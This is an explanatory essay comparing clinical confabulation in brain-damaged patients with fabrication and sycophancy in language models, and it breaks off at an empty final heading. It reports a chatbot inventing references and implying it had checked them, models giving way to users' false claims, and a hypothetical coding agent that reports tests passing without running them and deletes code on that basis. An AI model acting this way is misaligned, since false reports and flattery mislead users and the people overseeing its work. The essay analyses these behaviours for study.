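# Clinical confabulation and why language models fabricate to please

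## What confabulation is, and what it means for a model to fabricate or to please

Confabulation is a symptom, usually of brain damage, in which a person says or does something false without intending to deceive. For example, CA was a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in heavy drinkers. When a doctor asked how her illness had begun, she answered that it started with a bad sore throat and she couldn't swallow, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor.

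In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) print CA's answer beside that of another patient, CD, who said that she woke one morning with a strong headache, began throwing up and couldn't keep her eyes open. CD was 33 and was correctly describing the onset of herpes meningitis. A reader can't tell which answer is false without knowing that CA was 67 and therefore too old to be missing school.

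Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false answers that read just like true ones, and sometimes the false answer is the one the user seemed to want. Clinicians have been distinguishing similar-looking failures in people since the nineteenth century. Their distinctions help clarify what it would mean for fabricating and pleasing to have a single source, and how to test whether they do.

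### Confabulation and its causes

Clinicians have not settled on one definition of confabulation. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* traces the term from Sergei Korsakoff, who first described the symptom in 1889. Some later authors treated it as falsified memory in amnesia, and one treated it as an extreme form of lying. Most recent definitions do not treat it as lying. Dalla Barba and La Corte's definition covers statements and actions that are "unintentionally incongruous" with the patient's past, present or future situation. It includes actions because some patients act on their false accounts. One man, MB, tried to leave his hospital room for a taxi that he believed was waiting downstairs.

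In the 1995 chapter *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Moscovitch uses the phrase "honest lying" because the patient typically does not know that the account is false. Onlookers cannot see this directly and can misjudge whether the patient knows. Psychiatric Times describes Mr A, a 73-year-old who had a stroke after an artery burst in his brain. He told unfounded stories about his nursing home's staff, and the aides thought he was lying to get them into trouble.

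Much of what patients confabulate was once true. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man in a London hospital in the early 2000s who gave the year as 1976. C said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster and had been working as an aircraft technician the year before. Both had been true decades earlier. He also believed that his brother had moved abroad and that they had long been out of touch, though his brother was visiting him every week. Researchers disagree about how often confabulations are this ordinary. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic, whereas Moscovitch writes that commonplace accounts occur about as often as fantastic ones. They may disagree because their evidence comes from different patients.

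Confabulation has many causes besides Korsakoff's syndrome, including burst aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery (a small vessel that feeds the underside of the frontal lobes), Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, head injury and encephalitis. Healthy people also confabulate occasionally, particularly in experiments. Patients who confabulate unprompted often have damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. But Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain regions where damage has accompanied confabulation, and they conclude that it has no specific site.

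They do find that patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides, and with it the ability to form or recall memories of events, do not confabulate. An earlier review of 79 confabulating patients found no hippocampal damage in any of them. Psychiatric Times cites other work that ties some false answers on memory tests to hippocampal damage, so the claim is safest when limited to complete loss. The finding still suggests that confabulation depends on working parts of the brain as well as damaged ones, because something has to produce the false memory.

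### Language models, fabrication and sycophancy

A language model extends text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one of the more likely ones. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numerical weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, they refine it, often by having people compare or rate answers and then adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

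A neuron in a language model is a small unit of arithmetic, only loosely similar to a brain cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers study activations mainly through probes and activation steering. A probe is a simple classifier. The researcher records activations while the model answers many questions, marks each answer true or false, and fits the classifier to predict the mark from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new questions, information about truth is present at that point in the network, though the model may not use it. Activation steering tests whether the model uses such information. The researcher changes activations while the model runs, for instance by doubling the output of chosen neurons or setting it to zero, and checks whether the answers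 change.

A model fabricates when it outputs specific false content as though it were fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to a user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, is correctly told Canberra, and objects that it is Sydney. A model that then apologises and switches to Sydney is being sycophantic, but it has not invented anything, because the false answer came from the user.

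A model can fabricate and please the user in the same answer. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, mention the prompt "Explain why vaccines cause autism", which presents a falsehood as fact. A model that accepts this premise to go along with the user and makes up a biological pathway to explain it does both.

Fabricating and pleasing are harder to tell apart in longer exchanges. In *ChatGPT*, the psychiatrist Emsley (2023) describes asking an early version of the chatbot for literature linking the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to antipsychotic treatment. It supplied five references. One was a real study on a different matter, and he could not trace three of the others. When he told it to check one of the incorrect references, it apologised and gave him a corrected version, which was also wrong, as was a third version. He describes the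 chatbot's manner as "helpful, even eager", but the exchange doesn't show whether the eagerness produced the false references or whether the model would have produced them for anyone, in any tone.

### The dispute over the words

Most people call language models' fabrications "hallucinations", but some authors prefer "confabulations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that models have no sensory experiences. They describe confabulation as a mistaken reconstruction from existing knowledge and context, which is closer to what a model does. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word is less hurtful to people with mental illness, implies an absence of malice, and already covers things healthy people do.

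The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". Against "hallucination" they repeat the point about perception. They argue that "confabulation" has too many meanings to explain anything, and that narrowing it to memory makes it fit chatbots even less well, because a person who confabulates in that sense seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. They also hold that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, which chatbots do not do. This last objection relies on a contested view, since Moscovitch thinks confabulation usually serves no purpose. The objection about memory is harder to answer. De Boer and colleagues, who favour "confabulation" for text models, in effect concede it when they say that the likeness is in observable behaviour and that the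 underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

A third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech indifferent to truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that the term fits because nothing in next-word prediction checks whether the text is true. But the article applies the term to a model's true outputs as well as its false ones, so the term cannot distinguish errors from correct answers. The article also questions whether outputs connect to any internal representation of the world. That is hard to reconcile with work cited by Kalai and colleagues, which shows that a model's activations carry information about whether its answers are accurate.

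Engineers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists however one rewords the question or adjusts the sampling. Under their definitions, the sotorasib error is a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes gets the answer right. *ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with a subtle mistake, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose.

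Given how "confabulation" is currently used, it is clearer to keep the word for people and use "fabrication" for models. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". One drawback is that "fabrication" names a form of misconduct in research ethics, but it need not imply any intent when applied to a model.

### What "one mechanism" could mean

The claim that fabrication and sycophancy share a mechanism may mean that the same training pressure produces both. Kalai and colleagues offer half of such an account. They show that pretraining alone, which involves no user and no wish to please, will produce errors when facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, even if the training text is error-free. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

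An overlap between fabricating and pleasing becomes plausible in post-training. Most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune models to score well on these tests encourage guessing. If human raters also favour answers that agree with them, then guessing and agreeing are both rewarded because they look good to the grader. The point about agreement goes beyond Kalai and colleagues' argument, which concerns guessing.

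*H-Neurons* (2025) makes a different claim, that the two behaviours depend on a shared component inside the trained model. It identifies neurons whose activity correlates with false answers. Amplifying their activations made the models accept more false premises, follow more harmful instructions and become more sycophantic. The paper interprets this as over-compliance, a general tendency to put compliance ahead of accuracy. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) objects that the original work did not directly count how many neurons the different behaviours share, which such a claim requires.

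The weakest claim is that models which fabricate more also flatter more. This correlation is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a more capable model might both know more facts and defer less to a mistaken user. The two rates would then fall together across models even if the traits had no component in common. A shared cause in training doesn't guarantee a shared component either, because one training pressure can produce two separate mechanisms.

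When two symptoms occur in the same patients, which neuropsychologists call an association, they may share a cause, or the damage may have hit two neighbouring regions. For example, the anterior communicating artery feeds several structures. When it bursts, a patient may lose memory, start to confabulate and become irritable, as Mr A did. These changes may have little in common except that the same artery supplies the damaged regions.

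A patient who has lost one ability and kept another is better evidence that the two are distinct. Even then, the lost ability may just be more fragile, or its test may be harder. Researchers therefore usually look for a double dissociation, in which another patient shows the reverse pattern, because differences in severity alone cannot easily produce both patterns.

Poor memory alone cannot explain confabulation, because either can occur without the other. Kopelman's patient F, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within about a month. When psychologists tested her after three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115 but her memory index was still below 50, on scales where 100 is average. Psychiatric Times cites reports of patients who confabulate with no memory deficit, and adds that the severity of amnesia does not predict the tendency to confabulate.

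Two functions can still have something in common despite a double dissociation. Amnesia and confabulation can each occur without the other, but if Dalla Barba and La Corte are right about the hippocampus, both true and confabulated memories of events depend on it.

In models, researchers can look for the same pattern by intervening directly instead of waiting for the right patient. They would need one change that lowers sycophancy without affecting fabrication, and another that lowers fabrication without affecting sycophancy. The model must otherwise still work after each change, because steering strong enough to garble its output will shift every score at once, much as a large stroke does. Finding both changes would refute the claim that a single component fully controls both behaviours. The behaviours could still share a smaller part of their mechanism, and the result would not test the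 claim about training.

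## Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Confabulation may be more than one disorder. Some patients give false answers only when someone questions them, while others volunteer false accounts and try to leave the hospital to act on them. If these are separate disorders, anyone comparing confabulating patients with fabricating models has to specify which patients they mean.

### From Bonhoeffer to Kopelman

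The psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer drew an influential version of the distinction in 1901, in a book on the acute mental illnesses of heavy drinkers. He described "momentary" confabulations, remarks that filled a gap in memory and so spared the patient embarrassment, whether or not anyone had asked a question. He contrasted them with fantastic confabulations, stories much more elaborate than a patient would need to hide a gap.

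In 1972 Berlyne kept the terms "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation but narrowed the meaning of "momentary". According to *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), he held that a momentary confabulation always follows a question, concerns the patient's recent past and consists of a true memory displaced in time. Kopelman took up this emphasis on questioning in 1987. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023), he replaced "momentary" with "provoked" and "fantastic" with "spontaneous", which are now the most common terms.

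The term "spontaneous" does not cover quite the same cases as the older term "fantastic". "Fantastic" describes what a patient says, while "spontaneous" describes how the patient came to say it. A patient can give a mundane false account unprompted or answer a routine question with a wild story. Later researchers often conflated the two ideas. Schnider (2003) notes in a review that they added words such as "grandiose" and "wide-ranging" to the description of spontaneous confabulation because they assumed it was a more severe form of provoked confabulation.

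### Four forms and the evidence for them

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested that assumption in 16 patients with severe amnesia. To measure provoked confabulation, they had each patient learn a list of words and try to recall it, then counted the intrusions, meaning recalled words that were not on the list. Healthy people make about one intrusion in the whole test.

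Spontaneous confabulation is harder to measure because an examiner can never be sure of not having prompted it, perhaps just by supervising the patient. Schnider and his colleagues therefore recorded only whether a patient had ever acted on a spontaneous confabulation, instead of counting how many occurred. A patient who announced that he was going to give a speech to parliament did not meet this criterion, but he would have if he had packed a suitcase for the trip. Six of the 16 patients met it.

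These six did not make more intrusions than the other ten, which suggests that spontaneous confabulation is not just the severe form of provoked confabulation. One of them, a 58-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm, made no intrusions at all. Yet she walked into another patient's room saying it was her living room, and she left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although all her children were adults. Among the other ten, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car made 37 intrusions but never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief.

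This is a double dissociation, but it rests on few people, since only two of the six who acted on their confabulations made a normal number of intrusions. The criterion could also miss patients who are physically unable to act. One woman in the study, who was paralysed on her left side, told bizarre stories when questioned but never acted on them. Paralysis does not always stop patients from trying, however. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, describe paralysed patients who tried to get up to go to work or do housework, so staff had to restrain them to stop them from falling.

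Schnider and colleagues' second line of evidence came from a memory task in which patients had to disregard pictures familiar only from an earlier round. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test did worse than every other patient. Scores on the task did not predict intrusions.

Among these severely amnesic patients, those who made more intrusions also tended to recall more correct words after a delay and to produce more words in a test of verbal fluency. The researchers suggest that these patients search their damaged memories more broadly and so bring up more correct words and more false ones. Schnider connects this with Bonhoeffer's remark that such confabulation takes a certain mental agility. He adds that researchers can provoke confabulations in healthy people by pressing them for details of something they remember poorly, such as a holiday, whereas the confusion about reality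 behind spontaneous confabulation occurs only after brain damage. The correlation between intrusions and better memory needs caution, because Nahum and colleagues did not find it in their own patients.

By then Schnider had replaced the two types with four forms, which Nahum and colleagues tested in 29 amnesic patients.

| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Recalls something that was not in the test material | Adds words to a list |
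| Momentary confabulation | Says something false in answer to a question or in conversation | Makes up a reason why the hospital must be in another city |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on a false account, and is disoriented | Prepares for dinner guests who are not coming |
| Fantastic confabulation | Tells nonsensical or wildly implausible stories | Says that soldiers landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy |

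Intrusions occurred independently of the other forms of confabulation. The man who told the helicopter story gave 21 false answers to a questionnaire, more than any other patient, but made only one intrusion. A 19-year-old with a head injury made seven intrusions and gave only one false answer. Kopelman's term "provoked" covers both kinds of error, and Nahum and colleagues conclude that it is therefore of little use for identifying the mechanism.

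The other forms overlap. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave an average of about 10 false answers to the questionnaire, and the rest gave about 5. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out questions about the time and place, which disoriented patients are bound to get wrong. By definition, patients with the behavioural form also confabulate in conversation. The overlap isn't complete, because one man acted on his false beliefs but gave only one false answer. Similarly, Triviño and colleagues began with 24 patients whose relatives or doctors had reported spontaneous confabulations, and two of them produced none in a structured interview.

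Momentary confabulation seems to have several causes. The best single predictor in Nahum and colleagues' data was slowness on a task-switching test, which accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers among the 19 patients who took the questionnaire. A tendency to fill gaps and confusion about what belongs to the present also played a part. Only the behavioural form had a clear mechanism of its own. Schnider attributes this form to a failure of reality filtering, an early brain process that marks memories with no bearing on the present.

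### Routines recalled as single events

Dalla Barba and La Corte grant that Kopelman's two types of confabulation may have different causes, but they object that a number of confabulations fit neither type. One of their cases is hard to classify. While waiting for a CT scan, MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, whom the neurology department was admitting that day. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. The same false memory would count as a provoked confabulation if the radiologist had asked why MG was there, and as a spontaneous one if not.

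They instead sort confabulations by content. In the most common kind, which they call habits confabulation, the patient recalls a routine, a repeated event or a well-learned piece of information as a single event at a particular time. For example, a man who spent decades driving to the same office might say he drove there yesterday. He has the routine right but can no longer tell something he used to do from something he did once. The same confusion can extend to the future, as when patients who no longer work say they are going to work tomorrow.

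In *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia*, La Corte, Serra and colleagues (2010) put a standard set of questions to 10 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 8 confabulating patients with amnesia from various causes, and collected 424 confabulations. Habits confabulation made up 42% of those from the Alzheimer's patients and 62% of those from the amnesic patients. The figure of less than 5% for bizarre or fantastic accounts also comes from this line of work.

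Triviño and colleagues report a figure that seems very different, with fantastic confabulations in 12 of their 20 patients. But they counted patients rather than confabulations, so a patient who told one fantastic story among dozens of ordinary ones would count as a full case. Six of the 12 told such stories only sporadically. The study's definition of "fantastic" was also broad enough to include believing that the hospital was an art exhibition.

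La Corte and colleagues' percentages come entirely from answers to questions, so they can't show directly what patients say unprompted, but patients with the behavioural form do seem to draw on the same material. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files, believing that she was due in court. Both women were acting on habits, so their confabulations fit both Dalla Barba's category and Schnider's. The two classifications can coexist because Dalla Barba's concerns what a false account is made of, while Schnider's concerns whether the patient acts on it.

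Schnider also cites the lawyer's case to argue that even maximal damage to the hippocampus does not protect against confabulation, contrary to what Dalla Barba and La Corte maintain.

### Applying the types to a language model

People mostly use language models by asking them things, so "provoked" is the natural term to borrow. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) applies it to prompts that tell a model to use a nonexistent section of text. Models tend to follow the instruction, and the paper compares the prompt to a question that draws out a patient's false memory.

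Other researchers borrow the clinical term more loosely. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) wanted false answers that no model had written, so he had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, such a person might describe the correction of misfolded proteins. Marín calls this provoked confabulation, but mistaking a false answer for a memory is central to the clinical idea, and someone who knowingly writes down a guess has not made that mistake.

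The most direct attempt to carry Kopelman's types over to models is *The Character of Confabulation*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Its starting point is that accuracy scores hide how a model fails. A model that refuses two-thirds of the questions and a model that answers two-thirds of them with confident falsehoods can have the same accuracy. The study attributes three features of spontaneous confabulation to Kopelman and gives each a measurable stand-in:

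- For confident delivery, it uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.
- For narrative elaboration, it uses a ratio meant to capture how much supporting story surrounds the answer.
- For failed self-monitoring, it uses the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence.

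The method sorts answers into six categories, including "spontaneous" for confident, elaborate and coherent fabrications and "provoked" for briefer wrong answers. On 50 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a tiny model by 2026 standards, with and without written reasoning before its answers. The test used 200 of the model's outputs on trivia questions from TriviaQA. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and fabricated on 66% of them. The study classed 29% of all answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

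The study's labels are its weak part, because every answer followed a direct question, so all the fabrications were provoked in the clinical sense. The study instead separates more elaborate and confident fabrications from less elaborate and confident ones. Schnider and colleagues had already warned against using elaboration in this way. They called descriptions such as "elaborate" and "grandiose" arbitrary, because these qualities need not correspond to whether anything provoked the confabulation.

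Classifying confabulations by how elaborate they are would be liable to put two of their own patients in the wrong group. One man's confabulations were neither grandiose nor elaborate, but he counted as a spontaneous confabulator because he went to a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. The paralysed woman made up bizarre stories, but only in answer to questions. In language models, switching reasoning on also makes the model write more, which could affect a measure of elaboration whatever kind of error the model is making.

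The shift from refusing to fabricating is more informative, and it doesn't depend on the clinical labels. Changing one setting altered how the same trained model handled questions it could not answer. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of questions and answered 3% correctly, so it answered at most 28% wrongly. Turning reasoning on therefore increased both correct and false answers.

This resembles what Schnider and colleagues proposed for intrusions, where a broader search of a poor memory turns up more correct items and more false ones. The resemblance is loose, since Schnider's group compared different patients and the ICML study compared two settings of one model. Much of the change may also come from the model refusing less often. If every reply that wasn't a refusal was an attempt, the model got about 10% of its attempts right without reasoning and 17% with it. Reasoning therefore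 improved its answers somewhat but mainly made it answer far more often. Even so, the model's answers resemble provoked confabulation, including the 29% that the study calls spontaneous.

### Agents that report or act on things they never did

A language model produces nothing without some input, so one can always say that a prompt provoked its output. Schnider and colleagues faced much the same difficulty with patients and avoided it by looking at the patients' actions. That approach can work for a model that runs as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

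When ChatGPT "corrected" a false reference for Emsley, it implied that it had checked the reference. The nearest clinical match is a momentary confabulation, because ChatGPT was answering an instruction and did not act further on that claim. Matching the behavioural form takes more than reporting an action that never took place.

Suppose instead that a coding agent records in its working notes that a program passed all its tests, although it never ran them. If the agent only repeats this claim in its final report to the user, the error is still close to a momentary confabulation, because the task calls for a report. If it then deletes the old version because the new one "passed", it is acting on a test run that never happened, which is much closer to what the patient who packs her suitcase does.

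The match would be closer still if the agent persisted when the evidence contradicted it. One of Schnider's patients in Berne believed that he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" An experimenter could show the agent a log of its own commands that contains no test run, and see whether it withdraws the claim and restores what it deleted. If it immediately did both, it would lack a central feature of the behavioural form. If the log had been available to it all along, it would also differ from an amnesic patient, because it would have failed to use a record rather than lost one.

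The agent's false note might also resemble habits confabulation. Text about programming contains many accounts of people changing code, running the tests and reporting that they passed. A model trained on such text could produce the usual next step as though it had happened this time. If that is the cause, agents should invent routine steps more often than unusual ones, which researchers could check by comparing agents' reports with their logs.

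A report that the tests passed is also what the user hopes to hear, so it can't show whether the agent is following a routine or trying to please. A false report of an unwelcome action, such as an agent saying it had deleted a user's files when it had not, would be better evidence. Patients do confabulate events that nobody would wish for. One man in Nahum and colleagues' study believed that his wife and daughter had recently died and that he had to arrange their funeral, though both regularly visited him in hospital.

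## Filling a gap instead of saying "I don't know"

One of the oldest explanations of confabulation, and the most intuitive, is that patients who can't remember the answer to a doctor's question, such as what they did yesterday, are embarrassed to admit it and make something up. Dalla Barba and La Corte call this the gap-filling account and attribute it to Bonhoeffer and to the psychiatrists Pick and Bleuler. People could easily explain a chatbot's false reference the same way, by saying that it has no real one to give and invents one to avoid disappointing the user.

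The account holds only if the patient has a gap in memory, finds it unpleasant to leave the gap open, and invents an answer because of that unpleasantness. These conditions don't always occur together. A patient may have a gap without noticing it, notice it without minding, or mind it and still say "I don't know".

The account also fits badly with modern definitions of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe the supposed desire to fill gaps as "more or less intentional", but a patient who knew he was inventing an answer would be bluffing rather than confabulating. Defenders of the account must now suppose that embarrassment affects what the patient comes to believe without his realising it.

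Patients who confabulate usually have gaps in their memory. Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues, in *Confabulation: what is associated with its rise and fall?*, followed patients with brain injuries for nine months. Patients with worse memories, particularly of their own lives, confabulated more severely, and those whose memories improved confabulated less over time. Psychiatric Times, however, states that the severity of amnesia does not predict confabulation, perhaps because researchers have tested different kinds of memory. Errors of judgement, such as a poor estimate of how fast a horse can gallop, also predicted confabulation. So a gap may well contribute to confabulation, but the correlation doesn't show that patients have any motive to fill it.

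### Questions that nobody could answer

The main evidence against the gap-filling account comes from questions to which almost everyone has to say "I don't know". *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) used the Confabulation Battery, a set of 165 questions. Most of them can be answered, such as those about the patient's address or what happened in Paris in May 1968, but for 30 of them the correct response, at least for ordinary people, is "I don't know". Half of these 30 concern general facts, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, and half concern the patient's own past, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?"

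Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulating patients generally don't invent an answer when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, a day almost no one remembers. They conclude that the gap-filling account is wrong, because patients who invented something whenever they had a gap in memory would also invent an answer to this question.

The 2016 study shows how selective confabulation can be. Its 13 patients were severe confabulators, each of whom had confabulated on at least 40% of the questions about events in their own lives. They gave fewer correct answers to those questions than to any other kind. Yet they did about as well on the unanswerable questions as on basic personal facts such as their age and address, which were among their best results. The examiners had mixed the kinds of question together, so a patient could confabulate about last night's dinner and moments later admit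 to not knowing about a day in 1985. The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the test about a year later.

Healthy people gave more correct responses than the patients to every kind of question. The patients confabulated more on the unanswerable questions than when they defined words or said where they were and what the date was. The scoring may explain some of that difference. Raters counted a wrong year as a confabulation only if it was off by more than five years, whereas a made-up account of 13 March 1985 could hardly be scored as a minor error.

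A few patients do answer the unanswerable questions. Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, describe LM, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who consistently confabulated answers to them, even when asked what he had been wearing on the first day of summer in 1979. The researchers could not trace this to any more basic cognitive deficit or to an unusual pattern of brain damage. LM's consistency seems unusual, but Kopelman also reports a raised score on the unanswerable personal questions for C, the man who thought it was 1976, and a similar pattern in an earlier patient. Even so, C confabulated most on the battery's answerable questions about events in his own life.

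Someone who favours the gap-filling account could reply that forgetting yesterday is embarrassing, while forgetting an arbitrary day in 1985 isn't. This reply has some force, because the battery's results refute the claim that patients fill any gap they meet, but not the claim that they fill embarrassing ones. To test the second claim, researchers would need to vary the embarrassment while keeping the gap the same. For example, they could tell half the patients that most people on the ward have trouble remembering yesterday's lunch, then ask all of them what they ate. If embarrassment causes confabulation, the patients who were told this should confabulate less.

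Habits confabulation offers a different explanation of why patients confabulate about yesterday. A question about yesterday brings a routine to mind, but a random date in 1985 is much less likely to bring anything to mind, so the patient says "I don't know" like everyone else. On this view, a patient in hospital who says he went to work yesterday doesn't sense a gap, because he has what feels like a memory of that day. Explaining his answer would then require no motive.

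### Embarrassment and wishful thinking

Schnider thinks that gap-filling explains a certain proportion of momentary confabulations. However, his group found that a tendency to fill gaps was not associated with disorientation or with acting on confabulations. This makes sense, because a patient who walks out to meet an imaginary taxi is not answering anybody, and leaving the room does nothing to hide his poor memory. Schnider adds that the desire to fill gaps might still influence the content of such a patient's false ideas and how readily he talks about them.

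Feelings other than embarrassment could also shape a false memory. Some researchers think that patients confabulate a life better than their real one. Stammers (2018), in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, recounts a case that Conway and Tacchi published in 1996. OP, a woman with a brain injury, told elaborate stories about family holidays that could not have taken place. Her family had cut back their contact with her at the time, and Conway and Tacchi thought the stories gave her the support she lacked.

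Group studies have given mixed support to this idea. In her thesis, *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories*, Fotopoulou found that her patients' spontaneous confabulations were biased towards the positive. A recognition experiment confirmed the bias, over and above the patients' confusion about time and about what was real. In *Confabulation: Motivated reality monitoring*, Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms (2007) describe a similar recognition experiment comparing amnesic patients who confabulated with amnesic patients who did not. They varied whether the material was pleasant or unpleasant and which period it came from. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of confabulating from the effect of poor memory.

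Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010), in *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best*, found instead that confabulations were more often pleasant, and also more often unpleasant, than true memories. They collected true and false memories from 24 patients with memory disorders, and two judges rated each one as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The judges rated many as neutral. If patients confabulated mainly to cheer themselves up, only pleasant ratings should have been more common for confabulations.

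A positive bias could also arise without any wish. Most confabulations draw on the patient's old habits, which for someone now ill in hospital include working, driving and eating at home. A patient who simply mixed up past and present would therefore tend to describe a better situation than the real one. Such confusion can't easily explain the recognition experiment, but it makes the content of everyday confabulations weak evidence for wishful thinking.

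Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether emotion affects the brain process that Schnider, a co-author, holds responsible for the behavioural form of confabulation. They gave 19 healthy people a version of Schnider's picture task in which half the pictures were neutral and half pleasant. The same pictures appeared in two runs, and people had to say whether each picture had already appeared in the current run.

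The first time a picture appeared in the second run, participants responded correctly 96.2% of the time if it was pleasant and 96.7% if it was neutral. Scalp electrodes picked up the usual signal of reality filtering about a quarter to a third of a second after a picture appeared, and this signal did not differ significantly between pleasant and neutral pictures.

This is modest evidence against wishful thinking as a cause of the behavioural form. The study was small, and a pleasant landscape photograph is not much like the belief that one's family is coming to visit. Its participants also had healthy brains, and emotion might have more influence once reality filtering has broken down. The result doesn't bear on momentary confabulations, the form for which Schnider grants that a motive may matter.

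### When a conversation calls for an explanation

Another possibility is that people produce false answers because a conversation requires an answer. Coltheart (2017), in *Confabulation and conversation*, attributes confabulation to a general human "drive for causal understanding". On this view, brain damage gives the patient an abnormal experience, which the patient explains as anyone would, so the ability to explain need not be impaired.

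According to Stammers, Coltheart argues that confabulation typically begins when a clinician or experimenter asks people why they did something. They can't give the kind of true explanation the question calls for, but they sincerely offer an explanation anyway. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers tended to choose whichever garment was furthest to the right, even though the researchers kept changing the order of the garments. The shoppers said they chose it for its colour or the quality of its fabric. In another study, hypnotists suggested to healthy people that they would see a stranger in the mirror. Some explained their own reflection by saying that there must be a room behind the glass.

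Coltheart's account gives the speaker a different motive from the gap-filling account. Stammers describes this motive as the satisfaction of having explained something, which people can feel when they are alone and have nothing to be embarrassed about. One of her examples is Martha, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who took her care home for her own house and the other residents for guests. She tried to pour them coffee but couldn't work the unfamiliar pot, and she concluded that everyone had already had some, although nobody had asked her anything. Örulv and Hydén, the researchers who observed her, thought that this conclusion both explained the trouble with the pot and let her go on being a good host.

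The results from the Confabulation Battery are compatible with Coltheart's view, since a question about 13 March 1985 calls for a fact and gives the patient nothing puzzling to explain. But the account works much less well for a patient who adds words to a list he is trying to recall than for one who has to explain why he is in a strange building, because an extra word doesn't explain anything.

The listener may also make a false account more likely to go uncorrected. In *Momentary Confabulations as Interactional Achievements*, McVittie, McKinlay and colleagues analysed clinical interviews with confabulating patients. They found that the patients still had good conversational skills, and that interviewers tended to agree with doubtful accounts instead of challenging them.

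### Why scoring rewards a model for guessing

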